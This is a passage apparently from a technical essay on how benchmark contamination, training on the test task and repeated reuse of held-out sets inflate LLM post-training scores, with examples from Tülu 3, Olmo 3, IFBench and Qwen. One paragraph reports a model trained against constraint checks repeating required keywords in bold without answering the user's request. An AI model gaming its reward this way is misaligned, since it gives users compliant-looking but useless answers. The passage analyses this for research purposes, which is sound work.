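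The gap between IFEval and IFEval-OOD scores is weaker evidence than the ablation. A harder test lowers every model's score, and difficulty alone could produce similar gaps in five models with different recipes. The rankings also don't suggest that Tülu 3 specialised much more than the others. At 8B, it leads Llama 3.1 Instruct by 1.8 points on IFEval and trails it by 1.8 on IFEval-OOD. At 70B, it trails Llama by 4.8 points on IFEval and 6.7 on IFEval-OOD.

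Other developers did write similar data. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many technical reports describe synthetic data for instruction following, and that the report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model describes combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraint types.

### IFBench and training on more constraint types

Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, a benchmark with 300 prompts and 58 constraint types, none of which is in IFEval. IFBench is almost certainly an enlarged version of IFEval-OOD, though they don't mention that test. Ai2 researchers led both projects, and all six constraints that Lambert and colleagues give as examples of IFEval-OOD reappear in IFBench. The user requests in both tests come from unseen WildChat conversations.

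Tülu 3 8B scored 20.7 on IFBench after SFT, 25.5 after DPO and 28.9 after RLVR. RLVR therefore added 3.4 points on IFBench, compared with 0.4 on IFEval-OOD for the same two checkpoints. The measured effect of a training stage can evidently differ by three points between two versions of nearly the same test.

The researchers also wrote IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types for training. In their method, IF-RLVR, they attached several IFTrain and IFEval constraints at a time to ordinary prompts, then trained models with reinforcement learning on whether the answers met them. The table shows the method's effect on the Tülu 3 8B DPO checkpoint. For the last row, they combined the program's checks with a reward model that scores the general quality of an answer.

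| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After IF-RLVR with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With constraint checks alone, the score rose by 19 points on IFBench and 11 on IFEval. On IFBench's constraints about choosing and arranging words, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. An 8B model can therefore follow these constraints, which weakens the objection that IFEval-OOD was too hard for Tülu 3's persona data to have a visible effect.

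Some of the IFBench gain may come from training constraints that resemble the test constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues say that the two sets do not overlap, but several pairs are very similar.

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
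| Include a palindrome | Include ten palindromes of at least five letters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with a different first word |

The researchers chose IFTrain's constraints to cover skills that models lacked, such as counting, copying and formatting, and IFBench tests the same skills. IFTrain is therefore also data written with a benchmark in mind, although it targets broader skills than Tülu 3's persona data did. Some IFTrain constraints closely resemble IFBench constraints, and scores for each constraint type would show how much of the gain came from these close pairs. They probably don't account for most of it, because many IFBench constraints have no obvious counterpart in IFTrain.

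Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that training on more types of constraint, and more varied ones, improves generalisation. Their direct test is rather weak. They trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. Using all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types had less effect on the IFBench score. Because every run included all the IFTrain types, the experiment does not show what IFTrain contributed.

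In another experiment, gains depended on the range of values used in training, even within one type of constraint. Models trained on prompts that set a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences, then tested on maximums of 1 to 20, did worse on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as matching the range exactly, and often better.

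IF-RLVR raised the IFBench score by 19 points but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to ordinary requests, by 12 points. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, also rated the answers from before IF-RLVR as better responses to the underlying requests. One prompt asked for the best price for potted flowers and required certain keywords, and the model repeated the keywords in bold without solving the problem. Adding the reward model restored most of the AlpacaEval score but reduced the IFBench gain to about 5 points. The researchers describe the resulting model as scoring slightly lower on instruction following, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench.

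### When the two tests favour different recipes

A team that tunes its recipe on IFEval could make different choices from one that uses IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues applied IF-RLVR to three model families, starting from either the base model or an already post-trained version. Each cell gives the IFEval score, then the IFBench score.

| Family | Starting from the base model | Starting from the post-trained model |
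|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.2 / 54.1 | 92.2 / 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.8 / 53.7 | 89.1 / 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 / 46.6 | 74.5 / 44.6 |

In all three families, runs that started from the post-trained model scored higher on IFEval, while those that started from the base model scored higher on IFBench. The starting point may not be the cause, because the runs from base models used a template that told the model to reason before answering. Choosing a recipe by IFEval alone would still have led the team to reject the one that generalised better. IFBench is also an incomplete guide. The Qwen model trained from the base scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K, because it had received no other post-training.

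The choice of algorithm also looks less important on IFBench than on IFEval. Starting from the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint, the researchers trained one model with further DPO and another with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in IF-RLVR, on the same prompts. The GRPO model scored 10.0 points higher on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), a difference well within the noise for 300 prompts.

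### Instruction following in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for Olmo 3 Think 32B. The last row is for the model from the extended reinforcement learning run, which Ai2 released as Olmo 3.1.

| Checkpoint | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.9 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 |

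IFEval rose by 13.2 points and IFBench by 33.7 from DPO to the end of the longer run. The extra steps alone added 20.5 points on IFBench, about five times the standard error for a test of 300 prompts. The persona-data ablation showed the reverse pattern, with only IFEval changing.

How much this shows about generalisation depends on the constraints in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the IFBench team also worked on Olmo 3, so the data probably combined IFEval's constraint types with IFTrain's, as their recipe does. In that case, the IFEval gain shows that the model got better at the types it was trained on, and the IFBench gain shows substantial transfer to other types, helped somewhat by the close pairs. If the data included IFBench's own types, the IFBench gain would be no better evidence of generalisation than the IFEval gain. Anyone can check which types were included, because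 Ai2 has published the dataset.

IFBench is also in the suite the team uses to report results for its post-trained models. Choosing settings by their scores on that suite could have raised the IFBench result a little, but hardly by 20 points.

The same results include five other models with almost identical IFEval scores.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 85.8 | 36.4 |
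| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 85.3 | 57.7 |

Their IFBench scores differ by up to 26 points. Difficulty alone can't explain the gap between the two tests, because models with equal scores on one would then have roughly equal scores on the other. The models with low IFBench scores may have specialised in IFEval's constraints, or those with high scores may have trained on constraints more like IFBench's.

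### Overfitting or teaching a skill

Developers can reasonably defend writing such data on the grounds that people ask chatbots for three paragraphs or a list in a certain format, and a model that learns to comply is more useful. On this view, IFEval lists things a model should be able to do, and the purpose of post-training is to teach them.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) take a similar position in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. Their examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They also count selecting training data by the benchmark scores it produces, so a team can train on the test task without writing any examples for it.

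"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" criticizes the conclusions people draw from benchmark scores, based on a comparison of 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then finetuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. Models trained with more compute still scored higher, so the finetuning had not simply made all the models equal.

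To check this explanation, they finetuned copies of older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies gained an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and this advantage disappeared once the copies and the originals were both trained further on the same data.

Memorised test questions could also have helped the newer models, so the researchers looked at two more benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models showed no apparent advantage on these benchmarks in their usual format, but they did when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. That suggests the newer models were better at the multiple-choice format, since memorised answers should have helped in the original format too.

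A team could apply the same method to the persona-data ablation by taking the model trained with persona data and the one trained without it, finetuning both on the same large set of IFEval-style instructions, and scoring them again. If their IFEval scores converged, the original 19-point difference would reflect only how much each model had been trained on those constraints. The method is less suited to measuring a whole training stage, because the additional finetuning could undo some of the stage's effects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also warn that the method requires substantial finetuning and that suitable data can be expensive or unavailable.

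Whether Tülu 3's persona data counts as overfitting depends on what one claims the data improved. The data taught the model to follow 25 types of constraint, and the IFEval gain is good evidence of that. The ablation does not support the broader claim that the data improved precise instruction following in general, though developers usually present IFEval scores as a measure of that ability. Even IFBench covers only constraints that a program can check. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) adds FollowBench, where another language model judges whether responses meet constraints on matters such as content and style.

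### Official training splits in RLVR

GSM8K and MATH both come with official training problems, so training on them breaks no rule. But the resulting score measures how well a model handles new problems of the same kind, which is narrower than general mathematical ability.

Tülu 3's RLVR data contained 7,473 problems from GSM8K's training split and 7,500 from MATH's. The team reused the worked examples from the test prompts and judged answers to the MATH problems with the same flexible rule that produces the benchmark score. A model trained this way may score higher because it has improved at mathematics, become familiar with the style of the problems, or learned to write answers that the rule can find.

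IFEval has no official training split, but the team's 14,973 instruction-following prompts served as one because they combined the benchmark's constraint types with other requests.

Success on the training problems does not guarantee an equal gain on the test. In experiments on GSM8K alone, which went through the training split about 13 times, runs from an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint reached the same reward on the training problems, but the stronger starting model usually did better on the test set. RLVR also made small gains on DeepMind Mathematics, so some of the improvement may have carried over to other kinds of problem, but the team reports no such comparison at 405B, where RLVR raised MATH scores the most.

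The gain from RLVR would be easier to interpret if a team also finetuned the DPO checkpoint, from which RLVR starts, on worked solutions to the same GSM8K and MATH training problems. The team could then compare the two models on the official tests and on an unrelated mathematics benchmark. If they scored equally, practice on those problems would explain the gain as well as reinforcement learning does.

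## Removing benchmark questions from post-training data

Developers may train on a benchmark's official training problems but not on its test questions. They often train on test questions by accident, because many public datasets combine older ones whose contents are hard to trace. Developers usually look for test questions in training data by searching for shared wording, which works well for copies but often misses paraphrased questions.

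### Tülu 3's matching rule

Lambert and colleagues checked their training data against both the development suite and the unseen suite, in four steps.

1. Take only the prompts from the training data (in a conversation, the user's turns). The team ignored the answers because developers often regenerate them with another model.
2. Compare each test question with each training prompt. Mark a token of the test question as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens, called an 8-gram, that also occurs in the training prompt.
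3. Count the test question as overlapping if more than 50 percent of its tokens match the same training prompt.
4. Count a dataset as contaminated if its prompts overlap with more than 2 percent of the questions in any one benchmark.

Take this invented test question:

> A bakery sells muffins in boxes of 6. On Monday morning the owner packs as many full boxes as she can from 250 muffins and gives the leftover muffins to her neighbour. How many muffins does the neighbour get?

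Suppose a training prompt has the same wording as the test question, but with boxes of 8 and 350 muffins. If each word or number is one token, the test question has 39 tokens. An 8-gram that contains a changed number can't match, so neither number matches. The seven words before the "6" don't match either, because they are too few to form an 8-gram. The other 30 tokens, or 77 percent of the question, match, so the rule catches the overlap even though the answer has changed from 4 to 6.

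Now suppose the training prompt is a paraphrase:

> A bakery packs muffins six to a box. The baker has 250 muffins, fills as many boxes as she can and gives the rest to the woman next door. How many muffins does the woman get?

The answer is still 4, but the two texts never share more than two words in a row, so the rule counts no token as matching. It therefore misses the version that would help a model most on the test. It also misses any question shorter than eight tokens and any question that appears only in a training answer.

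Lambert and colleagues tried to detect paraphrased test questions with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. They also found that 8-gram matching already caught trivial variants, such as mathematics problems in which only the numbers differed.

Other projects use different settings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe with 9.01 million SFT examples, takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and searches for them in every turn of a conversation, including the model's answers. It drops any training example that contains at least half of a question's phrases. In the muffin question with changed numbers, exactly half of the possible phrases avoid the numbers, so the result would depend on which phrases the program picked. *Optimsyn*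 (2026) describes using Ai2's tool with 5-grams, a threshold of 0.3 and an additional embedding search. With 5-grams, 95 percent of the muffin question would match. Neither word-matching rule would catch the paraphrase.

The 2 percent limit in Tülu 3's last step also allows some overlap. A dataset could overlap with ten of IFEval's 541 prompts and still count as clean. Memorising 2 percent of a benchmark can't add more than two points to its score, which is small next to the effect of DPO on MATH at 8B but larger than the effect of RLVR. The limit also applies to each dataset separately, so several datasets together could contain a larger share of the benchmark.

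### What the Tülu 3 team removed

The largest removal was the 11.3 percent of NuminaMath-TIR that overlapped with MATH. Lambert and colleagues kept 64,312 problems from this dataset, which implies that they removed about 8,200. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so some test problems must have matched more than one training problem. Many of the removed problems were probably variants, not exact copies.

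The team also removed a few percent of Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, because of overlap with HumanEval. It removed 5.4 percent of the examples in the GPT-4 part of WildChat, 1.1 percent of those in WildGuardMix and 0.7 percent of those in WildJailbreak because they overlapped with the safety tests. WildChat consists of real conversations, and users may well have pasted in the same public jailbreak prompts that the safety tests use.

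Scores fell slightly after the rounds of decontamination. The earlier model may have memorised some of the deleted answers, or the deleted problems may have been good practice for the rest of the benchmark. The team could distinguish these explanations by comparing the models from before and after decontamination, separately on test questions with and without a match in the old data. Losing memorised answers would lower scores only on the matched questions, while losing practice would lower them on both groups.

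The team dropped every training dataset that overlapped with the unseen suite. They dropped a dataset that overlapped with the development suite only if a model trained without it did about as well. Otherwise, they kept the dataset and deleted the matching examples.

The team therefore used development scores to decide which contaminated datasets to keep. If removing a dataset lowers the MATH score, the dataset is likely to contain material close to MATH, possibly including paraphrases that an 8-gram search can't find. Under this rule, the team kept such a dataset and removed only the overlap that the search found. When a dataset overlapped with the unseen suite, the team removed all of it, including any paraphrases and legitimate practice material.

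This protects the unseen suite well, but it makes the comparison between the suites slightly unequal. Undetected overlap is more likely to raise development scores, while losing relevant practice data is more likely to lower unseen scores. Both effects would reduce the transfer ratio. In mathematics the difference was probably small at the SFT stage, since removing all the mathematics data lowered scores on DeepMind Mathematics about as much as on MATH. A team that wanted an even comparison could apply the same removal rule to both suites and choose that rule before looking at any scores.

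### Olmo 3's decon and the ZebraLogic puzzles

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a new tool called decon, mainly on midtraining data. Early on, it failed on SQuAD v2 and DROP, two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Such benchmarks are hard for any overlap search because each question comes with a passage that may appear in many other documents without the question.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe Olmo 3's pipeline as a search for 13-grams followed by further checks that run only where the search finds a match. A paraphrase with no shared 13-gram never reaches the later checks. They also surveyed nine model releases from seven developers, where n-gram lengths ranged from 10 to 20 tokens. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check for similar meaning, and it didn't describe the check. A search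 for 20-grams would miss even the muffin question with changed numbers, because its longest unchanged run is 16 words.

Ai2 reports Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test puzzles in Dolci, the collection of datasets for Olmo 3's post-training. The copies were in the data for the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning. Among puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70 percent. Any of the n-gram rules above would catch a word-for-word copy of a long puzzle, so this dataset evidently was not effectively checked against ZebraLogic. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

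Copies of test puzzles in the training data affect how to interpret Olmo 3 Instruct's published gains on ZebraLogic. The model scored 18 percent after SFT, 28.4 after DPO and 32.9 after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the DPO data, so they credit DPO's 10.4-point gain to better reasoning. They think the 4.5-point gain from reinforcement learning probably came from training on the test puzzles.

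That is plausible, but the average score can't confirm it. If memorisation caused the whole gain, scores on the copied puzzles would have risen by about 9 points and scores on the others would not have changed. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the final model on each group would show whether this happened. The comparison should use puzzles of similar size, because the copied ones tend to be larger and therefore harder.

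### Rephrased questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that standard decontamination misses rephrased test questions and that training on them raises a model's score on the originals. Their experiments used models of up to 13 billion parameters and benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

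Spiesberger and colleagues looked for this problem in Olmo 3's training data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example from which a model could learn enough to solve a particular test question, even if the wording differs, and they call training on such examples soft contamination. They searched a 1 percent sample of the pretraining and midtraining data, plus all the SFT and DPO data and the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the most similar training examples, then had Google's Gemini models judge whether these were duplicates.

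The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9 percent of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Olmo 3's own decontamination method removed only 5.83 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.10 percent of the MBPP ones. Combining it with four other methods raised the Codeforces share to only 10.87 percent, and combining it with six others raised the MBPP share to only 0.57 percent. These percentages are low partly because Ai2 had already filtered some of the data, so duplicates that its method could find were less likely to be there. They would probably be higher for raw data.

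In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. At that rate, comparing a test question with a hundred unrelated examples would produce about five false duplicates, so nearly every question would have at least one. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed some of these errors. On MBPP, about 40 percent of the closest matches were duplicates, far more than false positives could explain, so the general finding probably holds.

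These duplicates may not all amount to contamination. One MBPP task is to "sort a dictionary by value", and any large collection of Python code will contain examples of that. Another is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate in Dolci is to find the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both, but recognising this is a legitimate way to solve the MBPP task. In a sample of the confirmed duplicates, 43 percent of those for MBPP and 63 percent of those for Codeforces were of this type, with a different problem statement but an identical algorithm.

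### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. The table shows accuracy on the half with no duplicates in the finetuning data. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems, and this experiment used 250 of its murder mysteries, which were generated from logical outlines.

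| Finetuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Rewritten versions of the other half | 86.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Similar examples that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The MuSR score rose by about 20 points on mysteries that the model had not trained on. The ZebraLogic row for rewritten versions uses paraphrases alone, which did not improve the score on the unseen half. Training on rewritten MBPP solutions raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points and the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3 to 67.0.

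The researchers call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, where the score stayed at about 28 percent. The researchers acknowledge that TrueDetective may be too hard to show a real improvement, since random guessing scores about 24 percent. The MBPP result fits ordinary learning better, since the score rose more on HumanEval than on MBPP itself.

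The researchers also conclude that duplication, not similarity, causes the gains, because finetuning on similar non-duplicates did not help. That comparison is weak for MuSR. The closest examples in Olmo 3's data had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem among them. The model finetuned on duplicates was therefore trained to solve murder mysteries, while the comparison model was not. Because the gain was equally large on both halves of the benchmark, training on this type of problem seems to explain it better than knowledge of particular questions. Finetuning on fresh mysteries from the same generator would show which explanation is right.

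Another experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The researchers finetuned three base models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's SFT data, then repeated this with 500 of them replaced by rewritten MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test questions. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 questions was as follows.

| Base model | Without duplicates | With rewritten duplicates | With exact copies |
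|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

For Olmo 3, the size of the gain from duplicates depends on the number of passes through the training data. After five passes, the model without duplicates scored 57.4 and the model with them scored 56.5. After ten, the model with duplicates led by 11.4 points, partly because the other model had got worse. Comparing the better of the two checkpoints from each run reduces the lead to 5.0 points. Tülu 3's SFT stage made only two passes through its data.

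The researchers took their rate of four duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test question from MBPP, so the amount of duplication is realistic for that benchmark. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched. The experiment shows that a modest number of rewritten test questions can add ten points to a benchmark score, but not that this happened to any published MuSR score.

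When measuring the effect of each training stage, the main practical risk is that duplicates of benchmark questions enter at one stage and not another. All the Dolci datasets searched contained duplicates of MBPP tasks, and the SFT and DPO data also contained many duplicates of Codeforces problems. Part of a gain on these benchmarks at either stage could therefore come from training on the test problems. The researchers recommend reporting results on a related benchmark alongside each target benchmark, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance.

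### Questions that the base model had memorised

Clean post-training data doesn't help if the pretraining data contained the test questions. The checkpoints before and after a post-training stage share the same base model, but the contamination cancels out of the stage's measured effect only if both checkpoints retrieve the memorised answers equally well. A stage that makes those answers easier to retrieve will raise the score even if it adds no skill.

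This possibility became prominent in 2025, when Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics scores even with random or incorrect rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the model could not have learned mathematics from it. The same training improved Llama 3.1 8B's scores little or not at all.

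Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and checked whether the models could complete the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of exact completions. It uses the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen 2.5.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
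|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. A truncated problem often leaves out what the solver has to find, so skill alone can't explain this. Qwen's drop to zero on newer tests makes memorisation the obvious explanation.

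Memorisation of the benchmark does not by itself prove that it caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on problems with five and ten steps. Exact answers were rare, so they gave partial credit for being close:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

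where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

They also propose a mechanism based on GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in these experiments. GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20 percent of its previous value. According to their analysis, random rewards push the probability back up if it has fallen past this limit and back down if it has risen past it. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so only the upward push applies. A token at 0.5 can pass the limit in either direction,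 and the pushes balance. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which on a memorised problem is the correct solution.

This mechanism would work equally well on problems that the model solves confidently through skill. The arithmetic test does not fully rule out skill as the explanation, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and the model was less certain of its answers to them. Shao and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning brings out useful habits that Qwen already has, such as reasoning in code. A closer test would compare the gain from random rewards on memorised competition problems with the gain on new ones of similar difficulty. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how RLVR activates memorisation shortcuts inside the model.

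The original Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored much lower on MATH-500 with its official chat template than without one, because it had never trained on that format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

Memorisation may also explain why LIMR, one of the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues rescored, gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, could complete six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. Recalling three more memorised solutions would be enough to produce the gain. Tülu 3 is less exposed to this problem because it starts from Llama 3.1, whose 8B base model could complete very few MATH-500 problems.

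Teams can check a base model for memorised questions before they choose a development suite. The completion test needs no access to the pretraining data, though it can miss questions that appeared there only in paraphrase. A control run with random rewards takes more compute but tests for the stage effect directly. If random rewards raise the score nearly as much as correct ones, the gain is poor evidence that the model learned from the rewards.

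### Why clean data leaves selection bias

Removing every copy and paraphrase of the test questions would not remove selection bias, because luck in training and scoring would still affect the results. In the earlier example, with t = 0.5, b = 0.5 and s = 1.0, the benchmark gain of the highest-scoring of ten candidates was about 1.6 points larger than its gain on other tests. Differences in contamination between candidates would be part of b, the spread in benchmark-specific gains. If decontamination reduced b to zero, the gap would still be about 1.4 points. In practice b would stay above zero, because clean training data can still match a benchmark's format.

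Decontamination can itself add to overfitting on development benchmarks. The n-gram length, the matching threshold, and the choice between dropping a dataset and filtering it all affect the training mixture. If a team tries several of these options and keeps the one with the best development score, it has added more candidates to its recipe search.

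## How long a held-out suite stays held out

A benchmark is held out only from particular decisions. Tülu 3's scores on its unseen benchmarks played no part in choosing its recipe, but Lambert and colleagues then published them, and anyone who read them could use them to choose a recipe for the next project. Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst measures something, changes the analysis because of the result, and measures again on the same data.

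### How repeated looks add up

If a model guesses at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, it will score about 50 percent. If a team submits 400 such models and reports the best score, that score will be about 55 percent by luck alone. This is one-off best-of-n selection, because no model depends on the scores of the others.

A team can raise its test score much more by using earlier scores to build its next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the team submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50 percent, and takes their majority answer to each question. The kept sheets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 400 submissions, the combined sheet would score about 64 percent on the test but only 50 percent on new questions.

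With k submissions and n questions, the best single sheet's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(log k / n). The combined sheet's excess grows much faster with k, in proportion to √(k / n), until its score nears 100 percent. With 40,000 submissions, the best single sheet would score about 57 percent, and the combined sheet would get nearly every answer right.

Researchers can overfit a held-out suite without cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst used the holdout set only to check which variables to keep, retaining those that correlated with the label in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout set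 and 50 percent on fresh data.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simple limit on the damage. If everything an analyst has learned from a test fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ different things the analyst could have learned. The probability of a misleading result is then at most

2ᵏ · β

where β is the largest probability of a misleading result for any model chosen without looking at the test. On a test of 1,000 questions, the probability that such a model scores more than 7 points away from its true skill is at most 2 · exp(−2 · 0.07² · 1,000), or about 0.01 percent. After five yes-or-no decisions based on the test, the limit rises to 0.4 percent, and after ten it is 11 percent. After fourteen it exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be far lower, but a team that reads a full table of scores after every run can easily learn more than fourteen bits.

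### Rules for safer reuse

Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its scores on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

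With probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m queries are within τ of the truth while the budget lasts, provided that the size of the holdout set is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of queries appears only inside a logarithm, so the analyst can ask a great many. Only models that overfit the training set use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of such models the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout set's size.

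With the constants in the proof, these guarantees require a test set of about 55 million questions for 100 queries, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 percent confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. In their simulation, looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is simpler. It releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. A team therefore can't learn from small fluctuations. After k submissions, the probability that the reported best score is wrong by more than ε + η is at most

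exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1)

With 1,000 questions and 400 submissions, the best step size gives a margin of about 35 points at 95 percent confidence. That is too wide to be a useful guarantee, but 40,000 submissions would widen it only to 39 points. The method also did much better in practice than the formula guarantees. Blum and Hardt tried their majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels. An ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random submissions.

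Later work found limits to this protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A public benchmark could similarly need more examples when many teams tune on it and learn from each other's papers.

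Thresholdout and the Ladder both assume that the test questions are independent draws from the population the analyst cares about. Their guarantees can therefore cover new questions of the same kind, but not a different benchmark. If answer formatting explains why Tülu 3's DPO stage raised MATH much more than DeepMind Mathematics, the full gain would probably appear on new MATH problems too, and neither method would flag it.

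### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Image classification offers a good test of whether the problems the theory describes occur in practice. Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs, for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

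Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. These drops alone don't prove overfitting, because the new images might be harder. Recht and colleagues split the drop into an adaptivity gap, from tuning on the old test images; a distribution gap, from differences between the two image collections; and ordinary sampling error. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old images, later models would have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. The table compares an early neural network with the best model on each original test.

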